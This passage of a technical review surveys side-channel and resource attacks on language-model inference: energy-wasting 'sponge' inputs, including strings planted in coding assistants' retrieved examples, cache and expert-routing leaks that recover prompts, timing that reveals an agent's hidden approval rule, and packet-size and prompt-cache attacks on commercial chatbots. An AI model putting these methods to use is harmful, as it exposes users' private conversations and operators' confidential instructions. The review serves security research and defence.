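3. The attacker raises the threshold to 1 and repeats the search. If the change now comes at x = 6, then 6w + b = 1.
4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w = 1, so w = 0.5 and b = −2.

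In an image-recognition network, each pixel feeds into several outputs, so an attacker would do better to start with a corner pixel, which feeds into the fewest.

Because of its third step, the attack by Hua and colleagues depends on being able to control the threshold, a limitation that Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay point out in *AI Attacks AI*. It also relied on a hardware Trojan, a circuit planted in the device to record its memory traffic, and targeted an accelerator the researchers had designed themselves. Gupta and colleagues attacked a more realistic target, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA, using its power draw and timing. They trained classifiers on the traces and did not need to count zeros. The attack recovered layer types, kernel sizes and other parts of the architecture of a small image-recognition network with more than 95% accuracy.

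### Inputs designed to waste energy

If zeros save energy, an attacker might look for inputs that produce fewer of them. Shumailov and colleagues called inputs designed to make a network use more energy "sponge examples". Such inputs can affect a language model either by making more activations nonzero, which gives a system that skips zeros more work per token, or by making the model write more tokens.

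The first method can slow a model only by a limited amount. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that exploiting activation sparsity makes a language model about 1.3 to 1.5 times faster in practice. An input that destroyed all the sparsity would make the model take roughly 30 to 50% longer per token, plus any time the program spent looking for zeros. It would not cause this slowdown on a system that doesn't skip zeros.

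Recent work has concentrated on output length. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attacked coding assistants that look up example code before writing their own. The attacker adds a short, odd-looking but harmless string to the examples. The string is optimised to make the model less likely to produce the token that ends its reply, while keeping the rest of its output close to normal. The assistants wrote at least three times as much code, most of it superfluous, but kept 95 to 99% of their functional accuracy. Latency rose by up to 85% and energy use by up to 49%.

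None of this requires any change in sparsity. If the latency and energy figures come from the same runs, average power fell by about a fifth, since 1.49 / 1.85 is about 0.81. A monitor that checked only for unusually high wattage would have missed the attack, while one that added up the energy or counted the tokens would have detected a change.

### Does sparsity say anything about the input?

A few recent studies have found links between sparsity and how difficult a task is, how familiar it is, or whether the answer is correct. But almost every study defines sparsity differently, and the direction of the link changes with the definition.

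In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked at the last hidden state of a language model just before it answers. Their main measure of sparsity is the share of the total "energy" (the sum of the squared activations, not electrical energy) that comes from the largest 10% of activations. In a list of ten 1s, the largest 10% is one entry, which accounts for 10% of the total. If that entry were a 3, it would account for 9/18, or 50%. By this measure, the second list is sparser, though neither contains a zero.

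By this measure, harder inputs gave sparser hidden states. The pattern held across the five difficulty levels of a set of 500 maths problems, and when the researchers increased the number of options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20. It also held for longer texts, and for prompts containing a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. This last case differs from deception, because the model was given a false statement rather than knowingly making one.

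The trend is fairly convincing as an average but much less useful for judging one input, and Jin and colleagues themselves say that it is noisy for individual examples. In their sample of 10,000 maths problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would be enough to produce the p-values they report (below 10⁻¹¹⁷), but it would leave about 95% of the variation unexplained. Length also complicates the result, because extra answer options make a prompt longer as well as harder, and longer texts gave sparser states too.

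Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts linked by logical rules, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of activations held 29.6% of the energy for facts from the training data and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations of rules. Accuracy differed much more, at 81% for the training facts and 38% for the unfamiliar combinations. The smaller models showed no clear trend.

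Other researchers count active neurons, meaning individual entries in the feed-forward layers, and get seemingly opposite results. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer each problem from a maths competition 64 times. They counted a neuron as active if its contribution to any output token passed a threshold. Wrong answers activated substantially more neurons than right ones, even when the researchers compared answers at the same number of tokens. They attribute this to the model repeatedly changing its approach when it is on the wrong track. *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions generally falls as the number of active neurons rises.

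These results don't strictly contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who measured a single hidden state before the answer began. But the neuron count doesn't work equally well everywhere. Chen and colleagues also tried using it to choose among 64 answers, by picking the one with the fewest active neurons:

| Type of task | Average accuracy of all 64 answers | Accuracy of the answer with the fewest active neurons |
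|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 74.6% | 85.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 84.6% | 83.8% |

It helped a lot in maths but did slightly worse than a random pick in programming, so a threshold tuned on one kind of task could mislead on another. Using their own measure, Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the level of zeros models tolerated varied from task to task. Models tended to tolerate more zeros on the tasks they were better at, but there was no clear trend.

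All of these figures come from reading the activations directly. I know of no study that has measured the link between sparsity and difficulty from power, timing or memory traffic, and for most of these sparsity measures it is hard to see how one could. A hidden state with no zeros takes the same number of multiplications however concentrated it is. Similarly, a neuron that is below Chen and colleagues' threshold but not zero takes as many multiplications as one above it.

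The best candidate for a hardware test is a network whose inactive neurons output exactly zero. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes an experimental language-model design in which most neurons output zero at any moment. The researchers gave the model a random eight-letter word and then repeated the word seven times. In one layer, 4.0 to 7.5% of the neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. On a chip that skipped every zero, the steps that depend on those neurons could take up to three times as much work for the unfamiliar word. An observer would still have to distinguish this difference from the rest of the computation, and would learn only that something in the text was new to the model.

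## Expert routing and retained state on shared hardware

A mixture-of-experts model leaves some experts idle, which is a coarse kind of sparsity that changes how much work a chip does. A program on the same machine can detect these changes from delays in its own work, without a probe.

### What a program can learn from its own delays

If two programs take turns on a GPU, each one waits while the other runs. A program that repeatedly times the same small job can therefore detect when the other is running and for how long.

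Memory can give away more detail. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetching anything else takes roughly ten times as long. When two programs use the same file, they can share the cached copy. This lets an observer check whether the other program has just used a particular part of the file:

1. The observer removes that part from the cache.
2. The observer waits while the other program runs.
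3. The observer reads the part and times the read. A fast read means that the other program has brought it back into the cache.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this method on language models running on personal computers. A model looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. If an attacker can read the row for "clinic" quickly, the model has probably just processed "clinic". The model also looks up each token it writes in order to produce the next one, so the reply leaks as well as the prompt.

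The spy program needs no special privileges and no labelled traces from the victim's machine, but it must be able to open the model file. The lookup must also happen on the main processor, which is the default in most software for running models at home, even when a GPU does the rest of the work. The attack worked on nine of the ten programs that Gao and colleagues tested with a GPU. It failed on the tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the lookup on the GPU.

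The raw readings contained false tokens and missed some real ones. Decode produces tokens at a steady rhythm, so a lookup that breaks the rhythm is probably false and a gap probably marks a missing token. A language model trained on simulated noise made these corrections. The average edit distance was 5.2% for restored replies and 17.3% for restored prompts. Edit distance is roughly the share of characters that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the true text. Prompts are harder because the observed model looks up their tokens almost simultaneously, so the observer gets them in scrambled order. A second language model used the restored reply to help work out the order.

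The average prompt had only 24 tokens. On longer prompts, averaging 180 to 209 tokens depending on the model, the edit distance was 66 to 68%. Some of the success in recovering prompts also comes from the reply. In one comparison, the second language model reached an edit distance of 23.8% with the leaked prompt tokens and 44.8% with the reply alone. With the reply alone, it still passed the researchers' test for recovering the meaning in 95.8% of cases, so passing that test is weak evidence that the prompt itself leaked.

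### From hidden states to running time

The cache attack identifies tokens, but not what the model computes from them. Expert routing gives an observer some access to that computation. The router scores the experts using the token's hidden state, so a different hidden state can lead to different experts.

Suppose that a layer has four experts, that the router picks two for each token, and that the same three tokens follow two different pieces of earlier text:

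| Earlier text | Experts for token 1 | Experts for token 2 | Experts for token 3 | Different experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 4 |

Both cases involve six pairings of a token with an expert, so the amount of arithmetic is the same. But eager programs run each expert as a separate job, and each job takes time to start. If starting an expert takes 1 millisecond and each token it processes adds 0.1 milliseconds, the layer takes 3.6 milliseconds after text A and 4.6 after text B. Fused programs combine the experts into a fixed sequence of jobs, which should remove much of the difference.

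A complete record of the chosen experts is enough to reconstruct most of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct 32-token passages from such records, and it got 91.2% of the tokens right. They used the actual selections, whereas an observer who has to infer them from hardware will usually have a noisier record.

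Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, tried to obtain the record from hardware. Their main target was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per token. In decode, the model handles one token at a time, so an observer may be able to identify all six. In prefill, the program groups the prompt's tokens by expert, and the observer can learn only each expert's load:

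Lᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ

where Sᵢₜ is 1 if the router sends token t to expert i, and 0 otherwise. After text A in the example above, the loads of the four experts are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The researchers built four ways of getting this information:

| Method | Hardware | What it recovers | Agreement with the true record | Slowdown of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing competition for the processor's caches | CPU | Load | correlation 0.90 | 1.2% |
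| Removing experts from memory and timing their return | CPU | Chosen experts | 99.2% | 4.4% |
| Counting threads with NVIDIA's profiling tool | GPU | Load | correlation 0.99 | 7.9% |
| Timing the GPU's memory-address lookups | GPU | Chosen experts | 94.3% | 5.0% |

The third method reads a counter instead of measuring a delay, so an operator could block it by restricting access to the profiling tool. The two methods that identify individual experts become less accurate when the machine is busy. With three other users running the same model, their accuracy fell to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU.

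Ding and colleagues then used expert loads to guess which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health prompt mentioned. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time.

| Form of the prompt | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 64 experts per layer | TinyMixtral, 4 experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Short, in a template used for profiling | 99.9% | 47.3% |
| In a new template | 95.4% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 9.5% |

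These figures use the true loads. With loads measured through the hardware, accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was still 99.8%, but the researchers tested this only on the easiest prompts, which followed a short, familiar template. The free-text result, still about 65 times chance, is a better guide to what an ordinary conversation might leak. The attack on replies recovered 92.8% of tokens through the CPU and 82.5% through the GPU.

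### An agent's hidden approval rule

When a prompt names an illness, the model processes that name while the observer watches. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer could identify an instruction that the model had processed earlier.

The researchers targeted an agent, a language model that can use tools, for instance to delete files or send messages. An operator may put an approval rule in the agent's system prompt, the confidential instructions that come before every task. An attacker who knew which agents act without asking could use that to choose targets. The researchers wrote two rules of equal length in almost the same words, one requiring the agent to ask the user before taking a consequential action and the other requiring it to act first.

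Language-model programs save the numbers computed for earlier text in a key-value cache, so they don't have to process that text again. In the experiment, the rule was already in this cache before the observer started timing. The model then processed a task description that was identical under both rules. The rule could still affect the timing:

1. As the model processes each task token, it draws on the cached numbers from the rule.
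2. The token's hidden state therefore depends on the rule.
3. The router sometimes chooses different experts as a result.
4. The eager program runs each chosen expert separately, so the amount and timing of the GPU's work change.
5. The observer's own small GPU jobs take longer while the model is working.

The observer times only those jobs. It never reads the agent's prompt, reply or routing, and sends the agent no requests. Before the attack, it collects reference timings by running the same model on the same GPU with each rule and each task. It then averages the timings for two requests from the unknown agent and picks the rule whose reference timing is closer to that average.

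In the first test, the agent ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, on an A100. The observer's jobs took about 0.13 milliseconds longer whenever the model was working, which let the observer measure how long each request took. The observer identified the rule in 46 of 48 cases. An identical observer on a second GPU in the same server detected no activity. When the researchers gave it the true start time of every request, it got 21 of 48 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

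A larger test covered 120 scenarios, such as deleting data or changing permissions, each in five versions: nobody had approved the action, the action was approved, the approval had been revoked, the task was read-only, or the action was out of scope. Fu and colleagues fixed the classifier and their primary measure before collecting the reference data, and committed to their predictions before looking at the answers. This time the classifier counted how many of the observer's jobs ran slowly during each request.

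| Cases | Decisions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved actions (the primary measure) | 240 | 94.17% |
| All five versions | 1,200 | 91.08% |
| Tasks on which both rules give the same decision | 340 | 88.82% |
| Tasks on which the decisions differ | 860 | 91.98% |

The third row matters most here. If an agent asks for approval under either rule, an outsider can't tell from its decision which rule it has, yet timing revealed the rule in almost nine out of ten cases. "The same decision" refers to a single token. In a separate measurement that included writing the reply, the classifier was right in 53 of the 66 cases (80.3%) where the complete replies were identical.

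Different computations can lead to the same output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives an example in which swapping one expert for another leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because both experts produce the same result for the token and have equal routing weights.

An observer can therefore distinguish a hidden instruction from a known alternative even when the outputs are the same. But this classifier can only choose between two rules that the observer already has in full, and the two were equally common in the test. Each rule also appeared in only one wording, so the timing may depend on a rule's wording as much as on its meaning. The experiment doesn't test the agent's intentions, since the operator wrote the rule and the classifier only had to identify it.

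### Which part of the routing carries the signal

For all 24 tasks in the first test, the rule that used more distinct experts also took longer. This correlation doesn't show which features of the routing carry the information, so Fu and colleagues recorded the routing of another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and replayed it on separate hardware where they could control each feature.

In these experiments, a coding agent had either a rule requiring confirmation or a meaningless instruction of the same length. The researchers recorded which experts the model used on 32 tokens of a message about an obstacle, which came between the instruction and the agent's decision. A classifier given the full record identified the instruction with 98.3% balanced accuracy. The researchers then reduced the record to 144 numbers by dividing the experts in each of the 36 layers into four groups and counting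 the different experts used in each group.

They replayed these counts as bursts of memory traffic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. A second circuit on the same chip acted as the observer, timing its own memory transfers. As a control, they gave the observer a separate path to memory.

| What the researchers kept equal | Accuracy, shared path | Accuracy, separate path |
|---|---|---|
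| Nothing | 81.1% | 46.1% |
| Total traffic per request | 80.6% | 53.9% |
| Work in each layer, with only its path varying | 77.2% | 56.7% |

The second row shows that the signal doesn't depend on one instruction causing more work overall. The timing of the work also carried information, and accuracy fell to 47.8% when the researchers spread the work evenly over time. The third row shows that the choice of which groups of experts do the work also matters. These figures are rough because the test data came from only six code repositories and most of the shared-path results are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

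In another replay, the researchers used the counts to switch circuits on and off on another board and measured its power. They identified the instruction with 76.9% accuracy from one request and 87.5% when they averaged five. Padding the activity to a constant level reduced the five-request accuracy to 52.8% but required about 108% more active cycles. All of these replays show that a coarse physical signal can preserve the information in the routing, but they don't measure how much a server running gpt-oss-120b would leak.

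### The conditions for the timing attack

The attack on the running agent depended on several conditions:

- The observer knew both candidate rules and had the same model.
- It had recorded the exact task under both rules, on the same GPU.
- It knew the order of the requests and which ones came from the same agent.
- The agent handled one request at a time, and no third program was using that part of the GPU.
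- The program ran each expert separately.

The observer also had to share the agent's GPU instance. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into instances with their own computing and memory resources. An observer in a neighbouring instance detected no activity.

Some serving software might not leak in this way. Fu and colleagues examined a fused program in vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models, and found that each of 360 decode steps launched the same sequence of 216 GPU jobs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they examined decode and the attacker observes prefill. The jobs could also differ in how long they take.

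Observation was also costly. The more often the observer ran its timing jobs, the longer the agent had to wait:

| Pause between the observer's jobs | Accuracy | Agent's median latency |
|---|---|---|
| No observer | none | 2,504 ms |
| 5 ms | 62.5% | 3,790 ms |
| 1 ms | 93.8% | 7,466 ms |
| None | 95.8% | 11,846 ms |

The main results used the 1-millisecond pause, which roughly tripled the latency, so an operator who monitored response times would probably notice. Results with the gentler setting, which might escape attention, were only a little better than guessing.

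Operators could also keep the rule out of the model. In a final experiment, the model always proposed to act, and a separate program then applied the approval rule. The agent reached the same final decisions, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 37.5%, counting cases where it gave no answer as errors. This worked because the program had a trusted description of each action and its approval status, which is harder to obtain for an agent that can do almost anything.

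### Private facts in a fixed-size memory

A key-value cache grows with every token. Some newer language models replace part of it with a recurrent state, a fixed-size table of numbers that each token updates. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, a team that overlaps with the one behind *PolicySniff*, studied what this table retains. In one of their models, the update is

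S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

where S is the table, k determines where the token writes, v is what it writes, β is how strongly it overwrites the old content, α is how much of the old content survives in general, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave S unchanged.

In a table with two rows, where k = (1, 0), v = (3, 5) and α = 1, setting β = 1 changes the first row to (3, 5) and leaves the second unchanged. Setting β = 0.5 moves the first row halfway from its old content to (3, 5). Many tokens leave overlapping traces this way, so removing one entry cannot delete a fact.

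The researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B invented conversations containing private facts. They sampled 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in its recurrent state and reduced each to the count of 1s in an 8-bit code. From these counts, a classifier identified which of four private conditions a person had in 83.6% and 89.1% of cases in two runs, compared with 25% for guessing. It was less accurate at identifying a secret word, scoring 43.0% and 33.6%, where guessing would also score 25%. After 24 more turns of public conversation, the classifier still identified the condition in 42.2% of cases, compared with 21.1% for matched conversations with the fact removed.

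The state also influenced the model's next decision. Copying it from one conversation into another with a different response rule shifted that decision towards the first conversation's rule in all 384 pairs tested.

To find out whether these stored values affect power, Fu and colleagues built a circuit on a test board that read part of the state. The circuit performed the same steps in the same order for everyone, using the same multipliers, so only the stored values differed. For 64 people whose data it had not seen, the classifier identified the condition in 51 cases and the secret word in 42, where guessing would get about 16. With public values in place of the private ones, it got 18 and 15. Making every computation take the same time therefore doesn't hide the data. But a GPU would be a much harder target, because the board ran at only 10 MHz with a single multiplier, and the researchers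 averaged 25 executions for each trace, repeating every small step 64 times within each execution.

### Estimating age from a whole GPU's power

Fu and colleagues ran Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, an IBM model with both a recurrent state and experts, inside a MIG instance on an A100. That kind of partition had hidden the agent from the timing observer, but an ordinary user account could still read the power draw of the whole GPU. Power dropped when a job finished, so the observer could use the readings to tell how long the job had taken.

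Each job combined 15 copies of a known reference conversation with one private conversation, and all 16 continued with the same public tokens. If the reference conversation uses experts 1 to 6 at one layer and the private one uses experts 4 to 9, the program runs nine experts instead of six. The more the private conversation's routing differs from the reference, the longer the job takes. In a preliminary test, a job made only of reference conversations ran 1,920 expert computations for eight tokens. Adding a private conversation increased this by 209 to 465, and after many repetitions the job finished about 1.1 seconds later on average.

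The observer compared a private conversation with each of four references, which gave four rough measures of distance. A model trained on other authors then estimated the author's age from these distances. The test used comments by 60 synthetic authors with assigned ages.

To isolate the effect of the recurrent state, the researchers first took only that state from the private conversation and filled the rest of the model's memory from a common public text. They then repeated the experiment with everything the model had saved from the private conversation.

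| Basis for the estimate | Average error, only recurrent state private | Average error, whole session private |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of the training authors | 11.33 years | 11.33 years |
| Control jobs without the private conversation | 11.35 years | 11.02 years |
| Distances measured from power | 7.78 years | 9.64 years |
| Exact distances from software | 7.56 years | 8.32 years |

The first run shows that the recurrent state can affect the GPU's power readings enough to carry personal information. The power-based estimate was almost as good as one from the exact distances, so most of the remaining error comes from how little those distances reveal about age. In the second run, which is closer to a real service, the observer's estimate was only 1.7 years better than guessing the median age for everyone.

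Even the second run required unusual access, because the service had to let the observer add public text to someone else's saved conversation and repeat the same job many times. In the first run, measuring took more than five minutes per author. The researchers also had to choose age as the target in advance and train on authors whose ages they knew, so the method couldn't reveal an intention that nobody had already labelled.

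## Response timing in deployed language-model services

Anyone who can watch a user's internet connection, such as the internet provider or someone who controls the Wi-Fi router, can see when each part of a language model's answer arrives. They can time the model this way without sharing a chip with it.

### What an eavesdropper sees

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens soon after the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but an eavesdropper can still record each packet's size and arrival time.

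The arrival times depend partly on how fast the hardware worked. Packet size reflects the text instead, because the usual forms of encryption add only a constant, C, to the size of a message:

size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

A packet carrying only the word "unfortunately" is 11 bytes larger than one carrying only "no", whatever chip the model runs on. Studies of network traffic often give both packet size and timing to the same classifier, so readers can easily credit timing with information that came from packet size.

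### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question on this topic and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For background traffic, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, arrival times or both, then tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not in the training data.

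The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test.

The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in the paper's results table, although the text counts 17. Most of this success came from packet size. These are the best scores for six of the models:

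| Model | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Across all 28 models, the best timing-only scores ranged from 58% to 85%. Timing carried some information about the topic, but usually much less than packet size did. It did slightly better than size on the three Gemini models, which sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens at a time and so hid the lengths of individual tokens. The timing-only scores can reflect the number of packets in the answer as well as speed, because a list of arrival times shows both.

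McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if there were 10,000 background conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of these models, could find half.

These projections are based on a small sample. The paper's other precision figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 background conversations. A single false alarm among them would mean a false-positive rate of about 4 in 10,000, which would reduce precision from 100% to about 4% when the classifier finds a fifth of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

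All these results predate the providers' responses. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds a random amount of text to each packet. Microsoft says that its own fix copies OpenAI's and that Mistral's has a similar effect.

| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
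|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time (simulated) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets (simulated) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini, but sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Microsoft considers the attack on its padded service no longer practical. That may be right, since a small fall in this score can mean many more false alarms when the topic is rare, but the published test of padding doesn't include the 10,000-to-1 case. Padding also doesn't change the arrival times. Adding fake packets does, but in tests on eight models it lowered the timing-only scores by at most eight percentage points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

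### Predictable text arrives faster

*Whisper Leak* doesn't establish why timing differs between topics. One likely reason is speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token. The large model keeps the predicted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and discards the rest.

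Suppose that the small model takes 5 milliseconds per guess and the large model takes 40 milliseconds per pass. A round of four guesses then takes 4 × 5 + 40 = 60 milliseconds, however many of them turn out to be right:

| Outcome of the round | Tokens produced | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| All four guesses accepted | 4 | 15 ms |
| Two accepted, third rejected | 2 + 1 replacement | 20 ms |
| First guess rejected | 1 replacement | 60 ms |

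If the output lists the days of the week, the small model will probably predict every token correctly. Twelve such tokens take three rounds, or 180 milliseconds, while twelve tokens that the small model always gets wrong take twelve rounds, or 720 milliseconds. The eavesdropper sees the packets for the predictable text finish arriving sooner.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) reports that some commercial models respond faster to easy requests than to harder ones. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo preview was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the harder ones.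 OpenAI had not said how it served these models, so speculative decoding is only one possible cause.

Carlini and Nasr used timing alone to tell, with 94.7% accuracy, whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers. In a more realistic test, they used open-source models and simulated conversations about either medical problems or programming. After several exchanges, their classifier identified the topic in 89.5 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method used to speed up the model.

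Packet sizes can improve a timing attack. On Claude 3 Opus, Carlini and Nasr could initially tell the two number requests apart only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They used the packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held, adjusted the timings to match, and reached 100%. The same effect may explain why combining packet size and timing worked so much better than using either alone on Claude 3 Haiku in *Whisper Leak*.

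In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared the two signals directly. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with speculative decoding on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user, and tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions the user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Signal | Normal load | Simulated heavy load |
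|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Time between packets | 14.4% | 6.4% |

Packet size worked well because the server sent all the tokens from one round together, so a large packet meant that the large model had accepted several guesses. For the timing test, the researchers changed the server to send each token separately. Both signals came from the same pattern of accepted and rejected guesses, but the network and the server added far more noise to the timing. These scores are for a low-randomness setting. At a higher setting, packet size identified 24.0% of the questions and timing identified 4.8%.

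Timing can reveal more to someone who controls part of the prompt. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in a prompt and added a question about its first digit, worded so that the small model always answered "no". The large model accepted this guess if the true answer was "no", so the next token could follow quickly, and rejected it if the answer was "yes", which delayed the next token. After an automated search for the best wording, the delay revealed the correct answer 97.2% of the time, without the attacker seeing the reply. This was a laboratory test on open models, and the attack could only reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question chosen in advance.

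An attacker can also cause delays, so a slow answer doesn't necessarily mean the user asked something difficult. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs designed to make speculative decoding less efficient.

### Familiar prompts start sooner

If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the key-value cache it saved for that text and process only the rest. The first token of the answer then arrives sooner.

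This lets an attacker test a guess about how someone else's prompt begins. The attacker sends a prompt with the guessed beginning, and a fast first token suggests that another user has recently sent the same beginning. The attack works like the cache attack on personal computers, but requires only an account with the service.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same text by chance. They sent a prompt from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. They compared the response times for 250 of these second prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts, and counted a provider as caching only if a difference that large had less than about a one-in-100-million chance of arising without caching.

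Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. Response times for cached and new prompts overlapped, so a single measurement was not always conclusive. Most scores for telling the two apart were around 80% on the measure used in *Whisper Leak*. The scores stayed fairly steady for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but approached chance level for very short prompts. DeepSeek's service reported that it was reusing cached text, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times.

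Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. In principle, an attacker could try every possible next token and keep the one that was already cached. But Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single mistake would ruin every later step. The attacker also can't simply repeat a measurement, because the first attempt caches the attacker's own prompt. Song, Pang and colleagues did extract prompts in a simulation in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). According to Gu and colleagues, the simulation had no network delay, and the attack relied on clearing the cache between attempts and needed more than 200 measurements per token on average.

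After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache stops this leak between users, and should keep most of the speed gain because different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings.

The audit also found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, responded faster when a prompt shared only its beginning with an earlier one. The service can reuse computation from the earlier prompt in this way only if each token's computation does not depend on later tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore inferred that the model processes text in one direction, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

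### Longer answers take longer

Even without these optimisations, response time reveals roughly how long an answer is:

T ≈ T₁ + nτ

where T is the total response time, T₁ is the time to the first token, n is the number of further tokens and τ is the time per token. An observer can use this even when the service sends the whole answer at once.

Response time can reveal private information if the length of the answer depends on that information. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied models that sort a text into one of two categories, such as positive or negative, and explain the choice. The explanations tended to be longer for one category than for the other. By timing GPT-4o's responses over the internet, the researchers inferred the category with an average success rate of 74.7%. They made this easier by adding examples to the prompt that exaggerated the difference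 in length.

Zhang and colleagues also inferred the target language of translations, with average precision between 76% and 83% for three open models on a cloud server. The attacker divided the size of each encrypted reply by its response time to estimate the number of bytes per token, which differs between languages, and combined the results of 50 translations.

They suggest, but did not test, that timing could also expose hidden instructions. If a system prompt contains rules and the model explains each one the user has broken, a longer response would suggest more violations. An operator could try to prevent such leaks by asking for answers of a fixed length, but models don't always comply. Asking for a 60-word explanation reduced the success rate of the category attack from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o, but slightly increased it on Google's Gemma 2. Those figures assume that the attacker knows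 the exact number of tokens.

### Load, batching and changes to the service

Latency in deployed language-model services depends mainly on the length of the answer, how predictable its text is, and whether the server has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. Some topics tend to produce longer or more predictable answers, so an observer can infer the topic, but only statistically. None of these properties shows whether an answer is true.

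The three effects can also hide one another. In the speculative-decoding example, twelve predictable tokens took 180 milliseconds, as long as three unpredictable ones, so an observer couldn't tell from the total time alone which kind of answer the model had written.

Server load also makes response times harder to interpret. If the first token takes 0.4 seconds and each further token takes 25 milliseconds, an answer with 40 further tokens takes 1.4 seconds and one with 60 takes 1.9. If the server becomes busy and the time per further token doubles, the shorter answer takes 2.4 seconds, which is more than the longer answer took when the server was quiet.

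Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.987 between the number of tokens and the response time on a machine they controlled, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o. The number of tokens therefore left about 86% of the variation in GPT-4o's response time unexplained. Network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token varied more than twofold. The researchers partly corrected for this by sending their own requests at about the same time as the victim's to measure the server's speed.

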